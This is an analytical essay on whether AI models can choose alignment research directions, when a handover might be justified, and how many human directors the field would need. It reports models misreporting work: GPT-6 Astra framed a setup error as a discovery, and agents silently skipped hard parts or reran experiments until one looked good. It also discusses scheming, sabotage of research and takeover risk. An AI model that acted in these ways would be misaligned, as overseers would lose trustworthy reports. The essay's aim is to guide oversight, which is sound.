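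Fable 5 also got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so if the team calculated both figures in the same way, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. That is well below chance, which suggests that the model was applying a wrong rule fairly consistently.

Baig and colleagues found that when both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions discouraged this. This tendency probably caused some of their errors, since removing the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs out of 18. Swapping the order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points. A director who asks a model to compare proposals should probably hide the original question and try both orders, which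 takes almost no extra work.

If a model reached 77%, it could stand in for a colleague's opinion on fairly clear cases. We still wouldn't know whether the proposals it picked led to better research, because nobody carried out the projects. A model that learned to agree with the experts would also learn any mistakes they share. The filters removed the cases experts were unsure about, where a director would most want help.

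The proposals also cover a narrow range. One model wrote all of them, basing them on projects that one or two people could finish in four months. TASTE can't show whether a model would recognise an unusual idea that might take three years, or notice that both proposals were poor and suggest a better one.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested smaller decisions, using real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. In each session, a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model had done badly on a benchmark. Anthropic looked for moments when the researcher took a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered, and found 129.

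Various Claude models then received the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model with access to the session's outcome judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the step from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice had gone badly, so they don't show that Mythos Preview usually makes better research decisions than Anthropic's staff.

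Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which shows that it didn't simply favour AI-written answers.

The two sets can give a rough idea of how a model would do in ordinary work. If a tenth of a researcher's decisions are detours, the rest are strong, and the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer the model's step in 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24% of cases. For the judge to prefer the model's step half the time, about 68% of the researcher's decisions would have to be detours. Most real decisions are probably neither clear detours nor clearly strong, so these figures are only illustrative.

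Hindsight makes both sets harder to interpret. The detour set favours the model because the judge knew that the researcher's step had been unproductive, but nobody had tried the model's step, which might have been unproductive too. The other set favours the researcher because the judge knew that the researcher's step had worked. The fairest test would restart each session from the chosen moment and follow both suggestions, although that would take many more resources.

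The comparison between models is more trustworthy, because they were all tested on the same 129 moments against the same human choices. If the two results were independent samples, the rise from 51% to 64% would be about two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

This test gives little evidence about whether a model can notice when a decision is needed. Anthropic found the turning points by looking back at finished sessions, whereas a director has to notice during a session that it may be going wrong. The researchers had also already decided what to investigate. For now, the results support asking a model for a second opinion when an investigation seems stuck, but they don't justify letting it overrule a plan that is working.

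### Choosing an approach to a given problem

In the August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, agents could test their choices by training a model and seeing its score. Chen and colleagues used the same setup to ask whether a researcher's idea would give agents a better starting point.

They recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Participants had up to eight hours to propose a method. They could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures.

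The team first implemented each human idea as written, trained the model with three random seeds, and compared the results with the agents' best methods. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

This comparison probably makes the researchers look worse than they are. An agent that got a zero for failing on one benchmark could see which one it was and try again, but the researchers never had a chance to revise. The agents' result was also inflated because it was the best of many noisy measurements. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of ability.

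Cost is easier to compare. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so eight hours of work cost $1,200. Agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of processors. A company can get either one considered proposal from an expert or a two-day search by agents for about the same money.

The team then started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then try to improve it. They could bring in other ideas and abandon the original if something else clearly worked better after a fair trial. Both kinds of run reached similar scores. Giving five agents working together five different human ideas didn't help either.

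A good idea might make little difference here for several reasons. An agent that is free to abandon its starting point will often end up where it would have gone anyway. All the agents read a survey of earlier research, so the runs without a human idea still drew on human work. With thirty runs of each kind, spread over seven failures, a modest benefit could easily go undetected.

The human ideas may not have been very different from what agents would think of. A judge model rated their novelty at 36 out of 100 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the winning methods from ordinary agent runs. If the researchers mostly suggested ideas already in the literature, agents had little to gain from them. An idea that took an expert six months to develop might have helped more.

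The result supports letting agents choose a method when people have already chosen the failure and the benchmarks, as they had here, and when scoring is fast and fairly reliable. Chen and colleagues suggest much the same division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Agents did much worse on a harder version of this task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. That method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and had to beat a strong existing baseline.

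Fable 5 didn't improve on the baseline. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but its method slowed training and relied partly on rerunning almost identical experiments until one looked good. After adjusting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%.

Fable 5 couldn't match the published result even when the team gave it the original paper, so choosing a poor approach wasn't the whole problem. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper and also failed to match it. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. A researcher with more confidence in the method might have kept looking for the bug.

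The comparison also disadvantages the agents, because SDPO worked well enough to publish and most human attempts to invent a training method don't. In the August study, by contrast, the human work consisted of untested first drafts. A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same problem, budget and number of attempts.

### Choosing the problem

None of these studies let a model decide which problem to work on. A direct test would have people and agents each pick problems, fund both sets of projects, and wait to see which mattered more. That could take years, and the judges might still disagree. Baig and colleagues mention quicker substitutes other researchers have used, such as how often and how soon people cite a paper, but citations partly measure popularity. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

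Two other kinds of test come somewhat closer to measuring how well AI chooses research directions. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (July 2026) tests whether models can predict the experiments that good researchers ran after making a discovery. Claude Opus 4.8 split each of four alignment papers into separate claims. Seven models, given only the main finding, then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments per paper, and Opus 4.8 judged whether any matched the paper's own. A match had to change the same thing in the experiment, but the model didn't have to predict the result.

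| Paper | Hidden claims | Found by Fable 5 (average) | Found by GPT-5.5 (average) | Found by any model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 |

With 64 proposals per paper, Fable 5 found about 16 of the 36 hidden claims across the four papers. With four proposals per paper, it found 6.5. The larger figure mostly measures how widely a model can brainstorm, because a director would still have to work out which of the 64 proposals were worth running.

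Success depended more on the paper than on the model. The hardest paper, *Conditional Misalignment*, showed that a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes could look safe in ordinary tests, then misbehave when a question mentioned the sea. Models found the obvious next steps, such as varying the proportion of poisonous recipes. But five of the seven hidden claims concerned inoculation prompting, a training method in which the prompt openly asks for bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. No model connected the result to this method. Even when given one of the five claims, the three models retested found a closely related one in only about a quarter of runs.

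This could be the kind of leap that separates an excellent researcher from a competent one. It could also result from the instructions, which asked for controls and follow-ups based on the paper's own models, data and methods. Some of the rejected proposals were sensible, such as swapping the recipes so that the fish recipes were safe and the others poisonous. The original researchers tried only some of the many good ways to follow up the discovery.

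The study is also small, covering four papers with four runs for each setting. It originally reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised *Alignment Pretraining*, but a commenter pointed out that Haiku came out two months before the paper. The authors had asked models whether they recognised the text, and Haiku had apparently said yes when it couldn't have seen it. The commenter doubted that any of the models had memorised the papers, so the main results may still hold. But the commenter also questioned whether most research has the structure the method needs, with one main finding and a set of supporting experiments.

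Epoch AI tested broader judgement by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October 2026 round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch scored each result against the requirements it sets for employees, and the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

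The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Someone who accepted that finding might have started a line of research based on a setup error.

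In the November round, which included newer models, none of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again, while Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have models choose between human and AI proposals.

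Epoch studies trends in AI, so its tasks may not represent alignment research. A model would also have to do nearly everything well to meet the employee standard, so it could choose a good direction and still fail the task.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Differences between models can't explain the apparent contradiction. The agents in the August study, where starting from human ideas made no difference, ran on Opus 4.8. The same model scored within the range expected from guessing on TASTE.

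The tests did differ in what the AI had to match and in how much it could learn along the way:

| Test | Human comparison | Feedback during the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TASTE | Experts' clearest preferences | None |
| Next step | Choices that had led to detours | Results from earlier in the session |
| August study | Ideas that researchers couldn't revise | A score after every attempt |
| InnovationEval | One successful published method | The agent's own training runs |
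| Epoch AI's tasks | The standard for employees | Whatever the model checked itself |

Feedback probably explains most of the contrast between TASTE and the August study. Suppose only one method in 50 works, and an agent can't tell in advance which ones do. If it tries 150 methods at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If each attempt took four months and the budget covered only three, the chance would be about 6%. An agent with no taste can therefore look like a good researcher when it can make many attempts and score them reliably, which a director choosing between year-long projects can't do.

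Separating the four abilities doesn't explain why the August study and InnovationEval had such different results, since both asked agents to choose an approach and gave them ways to test it. The difficulty of the problems may explain the difference. The August agents worked on small models with plenty of room for improvement, while InnovationEval began from a strong baseline. Agents also seem to have trouble sticking with a good idea when the first few experiments fail, which would matter less when an acceptable method is easy to find.

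A fairly cheap experiment could show how much the August agents relied on trial and error. Researchers could give Opus 4.8 pairs of the papers that the agents wrote before training, ask which method scored higher, and ask people the same question. If the model did no better than chance, its success in August would have come almost entirely from trying so many methods. If it did well, its poor score on TASTE might reflect the difficulty of predicting experts' opinions more than an inability to tell which research will work.

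## When people might hand direction-setting to AI

Some researchers expect people to direct research for only a short time longer, while others don't foresee the human role ending. They mostly argue about when AI will be good enough at choosing research directions. A company that hands over that choice also needs a reason to believe the AI chooses well, and it may not have one until much later.

### How long human direction might last

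Anthropic offers two readings of its evidence in *When AI builds itself*. On the conservative reading, Claude never acquires good research taste, but people spend most of their time setting direction and each steers far more work than before. On the other, taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain why jokes are funny, work out what other people believe, and solve linguistic riddles.

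That pattern is real evidence, but those skills were easier to learn. Most people can tell within seconds whether someone has explained a joke correctly, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile. And Anthropic's direct evidence that AI's judgement is improving comes from choices within investigations that people had already picked. Anthropic thinks that in the most likely near future, people still set directions and judge results.

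In *The short age of dragon riders* (2026), the physicist Antoine Tilloy expects that period to be short. Tilloy agrees that the best public models still lack taste, and finds them worse than the best researchers at asking good questions and escaping dead ends. But models now improve by solving problems with checkable answers, so they no longer depend on new human text, and human ability doesn't limit them. Tilloy thinks growth in computing power alone should bring two more generations of improvement.

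This argument is strong for technical problem-solving but weaker for taste, because nobody can judge quickly enough for training whether a question was worth asking. A model would have to develop taste as a by-product of solving problems. That could happen, since a model that attempts thousands of problems may learn which approaches fail, but it is an extra assumption.

Another possibility is that AI development doesn't need much taste. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why, so a persistent search may be enough. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a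 couple of years, and possibly within months. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same progress. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering, which would make good ideas more valuable.

Even if Patel is right about making models more capable, the argument doesn't apply well to alignment, where results are harder to check and a team often has to understand why a method works. AI might therefore direct capability research well before anyone should let it direct alignment research. The people directing alignment research would then be under pressure to keep up.

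In March 2026, Africa forecast that AI wouldn't substantially automate research taste or alignment-specific judgement within 18 months (before September 2027). About halfway through that period, the forecast is holding up. Models still trail experts at predicting which proposals other experts prefer, and none has met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff's work. These results are also evidence against a suggestion from one person, which Africa reported as highly speculative, that people might not have better takes than AI by the end of 2026.

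Africa was less accurate about mathematics, where it expected AI to automate well-scoped work perhaps 6 to 12 months later than in empirical machine learning. By the autumn, AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, while Claude Fable 5 had failed to match a published training method even when given the paper. Africa had allowed that reasoning learned in one field might suddenly carry over to many others, and that a model might be able to find what people call taste through search. The forecast is a reasonable basis for planning the next few months, but a poor one for deciding what to train for over the next five years.

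Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in a July keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that research jobs will change radically but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly end them. Narayanan's reasoning, expanded in September, is that people can hand work to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it as a task. They keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. For instance, software companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need engineers. For a research director, the work between tasks might include noticing that two teams' results conflict, or that nobody is studying a particular failure.

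This account could fit almost any outcome, because whatever AI can't yet do can count as work between tasks. To test it, someone would have to list that work now and check in a year how much of it people still do. Narayanan also makes an exception for a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors, and a full handover of direction would help close that loop. Narayanan wants people to remain a bottleneck because that lets them stay in control. This is a good reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't show that companies will.

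### Ability and justified trust

Suppose a model can pick the better of two research programmes 80% of the time, but nobody will find out which programmes were better until 2030. The model already has the ability, but nobody has good grounds for relying on it. A team could also trust a poor model because its proposals read well and its picks worked out in a few easy cases.

A team could decide whether to hand direction-setting to an AI by comparing its track record with the human director's. The team can learn which is better only by following up decisions on which they disagree. If the two are equally good, each will be right in about half of these cases. The team would then need about 150 disagreements to have an 80% chance of ruling out, at the 5% level, that the AI is right less than 40% of the time. If they disagree on a third of decisions, this takes 450 decisions. For each disagreement,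 the team would have to run both the AI's preferred project and the director's, or 300 projects in all. Agents could do that in a few months if each project took two days, but it would be impractical for year-long programmes.

A long record also shows only how well the AI usually chooses. A model might choose well except where a research direction would expose its own faults. If a team found no sabotage in 150 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. If the model misbehaved only on important decisions, and few of the 150 were important, the sabotage rate on important decisions could be far higher. The team therefore also needs evidence about what the model is trying to do.

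A mistake at this stage can affect later models too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a new model will do alignment research, its safety assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next model.

### Two ways to show that an AI chooses well

Training a model on human approval won't settle the matter, because people's judgement of research directions may be wrong in consistent ways. Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives.

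One approach is to train the model on tasks that people can check, and predict how far the skill will carry over. A developer might reward a model for picking projects that succeed within a few days, then test it on projects that take one month and six months. If its accuracy fell only slightly, say from 80% to 77% and 74%, the developer might guess that its accuracy would be about 70% on programmes lasting several years.

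But nobody can check that last guess in time. Unlike short programmes, long ones often start before anyone has a clear question. A model rewarded for its work on quick projects might simply have learned to prefer them. The developer could gain some confidence by repeatedly predicting how a skill will carry over and then measuring the result. So far, alignment researchers have had little success with such predictions. For instance, nobody foresaw that the best method from Anthropic's April project would do twice as well on maths as on coding.

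A company can get some answers from history without waiting. In *Training AI to do alignment research*, Joshua Clymer proposes a test that withholds data from after 2020 and covers forecasts as well as key results in major research fields. The test would be fairly demanding, but the company would have to train a separate model on the older data, and that model might be much weaker than the one the company wants to trust. The historical record also covers only the directions that people took, so the company couldn't use it to confirm that an unusual choice would have succeeded.

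Clymer also imagines a more personal test, in which an agent convinces Clymer of one mistake and then says it has 20 more to discuss. This would impress many researchers, but it would be weak evidence that the agent is right on questions that people judge badly, because a persuasive agent could impress them just as much when it was wrong.

The other alternative is to use AI to improve human judgement. One model could propose a research plan and another could criticise it, or a person could judge the plan in smaller parts. Bowkis and colleagues' objection about shared assumptions applies here too. Direction-setting adds another difficulty, because the director can look into a problem that an AI critic says the plan ignores, but has nothing to look into if the critic reports that nothing is missing. This help should therefore improve people's judgement of what a plan contains more than their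 judgement of what it leaves out.

A team could measure part of this weakness by removing an important consideration from some plans and counting how often people with AI help notice the omission. The result would apply only to considerations that someone on the team already knew about.

### Conditions for a handover

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that can safely do alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. To get there, people need to be able to evaluate the research, and they need to either prevent scheming or get expert-level work even from models that scheme. They also need enough time, data, computing power and staff.

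A company with such an AI doesn't have to hand over direction-setting right away. Carlsmith thinks people could keep reviewing the research as it appears and step in only when they see a problem, for as long as their review adds something.

Clymer separates the question of whether agents are capable enough from the question of whether developers can trust them, and expects trust to be harder to verify. Clymer gives four arguments that developers could combine:

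- the agents are roughly aligned and will stay that way until they finish the task;
- they can't subvert the automatic controls on them;
- experience with supervised research suggests that more human study of the decision would add little;
- the agents have incentives to behave as safely as people would.

The argument from supervised research is unusual because it makes readiness depend partly on the human reviewers. A company would be ready to hand over direction-setting when further checking had stopped changing its mind. But reviewers can stop finding problems either because few remain or because the remaining ones are too subtle for them. Planting some subtle faults and seeing whether the reviewers catch them would help show which is true.

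Leike is more optimistic, partly because he thinks people need to do less. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves, people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects people to be able to understand such a model's work, since it is in their own field. If the model lacked taste, they could train it on examples of good taste, let it try many ideas and filter the findings, or have it replicate the most interesting findings several times. Leike notes that Claude has passed his team's research brainstorming interview since Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025.

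Trying many ideas worked well in Anthropic's August study, where ideas could be filtered by score. When findings are hard to judge, filtering them takes taste, and doing well in a brainstorming interview doesn't show that a model can choose among its ideas. People may also understand any one piece of an agent's work but be unable to read all of it. A reader of Leike's essay adds that research involves small judgements throughout, down to what to plot and which patterns to flag, so nobody can isolate the part that needs taste and check only that. Leike is right, though, that the fair comparison is with human directors, who also make mistakes that nobody measures.

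Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for handing over nearly everything, including strategy. The AI must not be scheming, must do good work on tasks that people can't check, and must be wise, which includes judging well when feedback is poor or absent. Redwood recommends choosing a model only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker models are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. This may not slow the work much, since a model no smarter than a top expert might still work more than 30 times as fast.

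Redwood hopes that the first model wouldn't have to be perfect, because a good enough one would make its successors better aligned and wiser. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how hard it would be.

### Arrangements short of a full handover

A team can also hand over one kind of decision at a time. Redwood suggests, for example, that people could keep making strategic choices until a later model can make them.

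| Arrangement | What people still decide | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI proposes and people veto | Whether each direction goes ahead | People see only what the AI proposes |
| AI directs work whose results people can check | The area, the tests and the limits | Work may drift towards whatever is measurable |
| People set a portfolio and AI allocates within it | The categories, their budgets and when to stop | AI may neglect the hardest problems in each category |

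Letting a human director veto the AI's proposals is the easiest arrangement to start with. However, if the AI produces 200 proposals and the director has time to read only ten, whoever ranks them makes most of the decisions. The director could write their own short list of directions before seeing the AI's, and read a few randomly chosen proposals that the AI ranked low.

AI can already direct some work whose results can be checked, as it did in the August study when agents chose their own methods. Before letting AI choose projects as well, a team should look for the kind of track record described above, from the same area of research. The gains should also hold up on tests that the AI never used.

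People might divide the budget into a portfolio, with 40% for detecting deception, 40% for training methods and 20% for failures that nobody can measure yet, and let the AI move money between projects within each category. If the AI wasted the whole 20%, the other 80% would be unaffected. But the budget doesn't limit the damage from a false conclusion, because one cheap, misleading study could persuade a company to release a dangerous model. People should therefore keep control of replications and of the work that feeds directly into safety assessments. An AI also shouldn't decide how much money goes into looking for its own faults.

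Before letting the AI direct a portfolio of projects, the team should have more than a good record on quick projects. It should also have predicted how well the AI would choose in at least a few new areas and found those predictions correct. The team could also plant a warning sign in one project's results to see whether the AI follows it up. For a full handover, the team would need evidence about the model's aims that doesn't rely on tests the model might recognise, and agreement from outside reviewers.

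The team should also decide what would make it take back control. If an AI hid an unfavourable result, for example, the team could return to approving every direction. That works only if people can still do the job, so they should keep making some choices without AI.

### What time pressure could do

These tests take time, and companies may not have much. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up. METR was still reviewing Anthropic's pace at the time. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

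Evidence about models already arrives late. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's July models were still below the early warning threshold came out 16 weeks after the date they referred to. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months, so it may have nearly doubled in those 16 weeks. A team that spent as long building a model's track record might have replaced the model by the time it had good evidence.

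A serious argument for handing over early in these conditions is that human oversight slows the work, and a less careful competitor may cause a disaster in the meantime. Suppose a handover today has a 20% chance of going badly, each month of further testing cuts the remaining chance by a tenth, and each month of delay adds one percentage point of outside risk. The first month of testing removes two points of risk and adds one, so it is worth waiting. The reduction shrinks each month, and after seven months it is smaller than the risk added by waiting. By then the combined risk has fallen from 20% to about 17%. If the outside risk were three points a month, the team should hand over immediately.

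The decision therefore depends heavily on an outside risk that nobody has measured, and a company that wants to move fast has a reason to estimate it high. Redwood thinks a rushed handover is probably the best option if a company can't get more time, but says it would carry huge risks and that getting more time would be far better. It tentatively estimates that AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with only about a month's lead over competitors. That estimate assumes the handover starts well, which is harder to achieve in a rush.

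AI companies have begun to discuss ways to gain time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and wouldn't cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. If taste comes mainly from reinforcement learning, as Tilloy's argument implies, a model could become able to direct research without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

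Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version until it is safe. But Anthropic expects to slow down or pause only if other leading developers verifiably do the same, since stopping alone would mainly change who is in the lead.

A research team can't settle that, but it can write down its conditions for a handover before it is under pressure to make one, and ask someone outside the project to check whether it has met them. If it hands over before meeting them all, it should record which ones it skipped, so that people know where to look first when something seems wrong.

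## How many such jobs the field can support

People could keep directing alignment research for years while the field needs fewer of them. If agents let one person do the work of ten, the field must do ten times as much research to keep the same number of people employed. Whether that happens depends on what a project costs, how much companies and funders spend, how much human time each project takes, and how many questions are worth studying.

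### Why automation doesn't always reduce employment

Automation takes tasks away from people, but it can also lead to new tasks that people do better than machines, and these restore some of the lost demand for labour. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, summarise one mechanism, in which automation lowers wages and so makes it more attractive to create tasks for people.

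New tasks can appear in alignment research without a fall in wages. For example, the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would create the job of testing whether researchers understand their experiments. Nobody needed to do this when researchers ran the experiments themselves.

Benjamin Todd argues in 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* that partial automation can raise employment in a job before fuller automation reduces it. After cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of tellers per bank branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches became much cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for about two decades. It peaked in 2008 and has since fallen, probably because of online banking.

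With 13 tellers per branch instead of 21, banks needed about 62% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. If agents cut the human time on a research project from 40 hours to 10, the field would have to run four times as many projects to employ the same number of people.

Todd also cites an economic model from Epoch AI in which average wages rise about tenfold, then crash once AI can do every task. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising instead. The model covers the whole economy, where people can move into whatever work is left. A single research field may run out of useful projects much sooner.

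### When cheap problem-solvers raise demand for experts

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano modelled firms as knowledge hierarchies. In his model, workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to a more knowledgeable "solver", who deals only with these exceptions. Alfred Sloan, who headed General Motors, described his job similarly in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

A research director is a bit like a solver whose workers are agents. Let a be the share of problems that agents solve alone, and let h be the time the director spends on one request for help, as a fraction of the time an agent spends on one problem. In Ide and Talamàs's version of the model, one director can then support n agents:

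n = 1 / (h × (1 − a))

If h is 0.1 and agents solve 80% of their problems, one director can support 50 agents. If they solve 90%, the director can support 100.

Better agents therefore need less help each, but cheap agents also make it worthwhile to attempt more problems. Ide and Talamàs find that the overall effect depends on how AI compares with the people already doing the work. "Basic" AI, which has about as much knowledge as the human workers had before it arrived, makes routine work cheaper. This increases demand for solvers, so some workers become solvers. "Advanced" AI has as much knowledge as the human solvers had and competes with them, so the least knowledgeable solvers return to routine work.

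The most knowledgeable people are better off with either kind of AI than with none, but further progress can still reduce their advantage. In the model, a director who can solve a share z of all problems earns n × (z − a), which is the number of agents multiplied by the extra share of problems the director can solve. For a director who can solve 95%, with h at 0.1, this gives:

| Share that agents solve alone | Agents per director | Extra share the director can solve | Director's pay (in solved problems) |
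| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 | 45% | 9 |
| 80% | 50 | 15% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 5% | 5 |

The director supervises more and more agents but adds less to the work of each. Someone who could solve every problem would earn 10 in all three cases. So a director needs to be good at the job and also stay well ahead of the agents.

Three of the model's assumptions fit alignment research badly. One is that workers know when they are stuck and ask for help. The agents that Greenblatt used often skipped the hard parts of a project without mentioning it. A director therefore also has to check work that agents report as finished, so human time per project probably falls more slowly than the formula implies.

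The model also ranks everyone's knowledge on a single scale. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), knowledge has two dimensions, and a problem may need enough of both. An agent might be good at statistics but bad at judging what a result means for safety, while a researcher has the opposite strengths. Together they could solve problems that neither could solve alone, so a director might remain useful even when agents are better at most things.

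Ide and Talamàs assume that there are always more problems than people and AI can work on, so nobody is unemployed. In an extension of their model where computing power outstrips the supply of problems, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and only the most knowledgeable people still have work. The number of jobs in alignment research could therefore depend as much on the number of worthwhile questions as on the ability of the agents.

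### A simple staffing estimate

The number of directors the field needs is:

directors = projects per year × human hours per project / working hours per person per year

If companies and funders spend $100 million a year on agents, and each project costs $18,000, the figure Anthropic gave for its April 2026 study, they can fund about 5,560 projects a year. If each project takes 40 hours of a director's time and a director works 1,600 hours a year, the field needs about 139 directors. At 10 hours per project, it needs about 35.

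This assumes that directors' pay comes out of another budget, but their time is expensive. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers, 40 hours cost $6,000, so a project really costs $24,000. If the $100 million has to cover pay as well, it buys about 4,170 projects and employs 104 directors. The table shows both versions:

| Scenario | Directors, if pay is separate | Directors, if the budget includes pay |
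| --- | --- | --- |
| $18,000 and 40 hours per project | 139 | 104 |
| Automated review cuts the time to 10 hours | 35 | 32 |
| The budget doubles to $200 million | 278 | 208 |
| Agents cost a tenth as much ($1,800 per project) | 1,389 | 321 |
| Agents cost a tenth as much and projects take 10 hours | 347 | 189 |
| Projects need bigger models and cost $180,000 | 14 | 13 |
| Only 1,000 questions a year are worth asking | 25 | 25 |

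In this estimate, the number of jobs rises as agents get cheaper and falls as review is automated. If automation cuts review from 40 hours per project to 10, the cost of a project drops only from $24,000 to $19,500, because most of the money goes to the agents. The same budget then pays for 23% more projects, but keeping everyone employed would take four times as many. For the bank-teller effect to preserve these jobs, agents would have to be much cheaper or the budget much larger.

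Cheaper agents can also add only a limited number of jobs. Even if agents were free, $100 million would pay for only 417 directors at $240,000 a year each. Those directors would need nearly 17,000 questions a year.

The hours per project are the most uncertain number. In an exercise described by Kwa (2026), three METR researchers spent two hours pretending to have AI that could do tasks lasting about 200 human hours. Most participants thought they would get three to five times as much done as with the AI of February 2026. Kwa also sketched a future project on whether several agents could secretly sabotage research together. Agents would do only about eight hours of work in six weeks. The researcher would spend around nine working days choosing the idea, fixing faulty tasks, reading what the models did and writing it up, not counting other people's review time. If each project took those 72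 hours, the $100 million example would need 250 directors instead of 139.

That sketch is for a careful evaluation that METR would publish, so it probably overstates the time for a routine experiment. However, human time may fall more slowly than agents improve. METR (2026) notes that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take longer. If a director goes from stepping in 20 times for two hours each to ten times for three hours each, the total falls from 40 hours to 30 rather than 20.

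People can also choose to do more checking. If each comprehension audit takes about 45 auditor-hours, auditing one project in 20 would add eight full-time jobs to the original example. Auditing every project would add about 156, more than the number of directors. The size of the reinstatement effect here therefore depends partly on how much unexamined work companies and regulators will accept.

### Comparing the estimate with today's workforce

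In September 2025, 68 organisations doing technical AI safety research had roughly 620 full-time-equivalent staff, up from about 300 people in 2022. About 500 more worked on policy, governance and other non-technical areas. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate would reach around 750 by autumn 2026.

These numbers are probably too low. They leave out many Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. One university centre listed with ten staff has about 18, according to someone who works there. The total also includes only 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, which look low for companies of their size.

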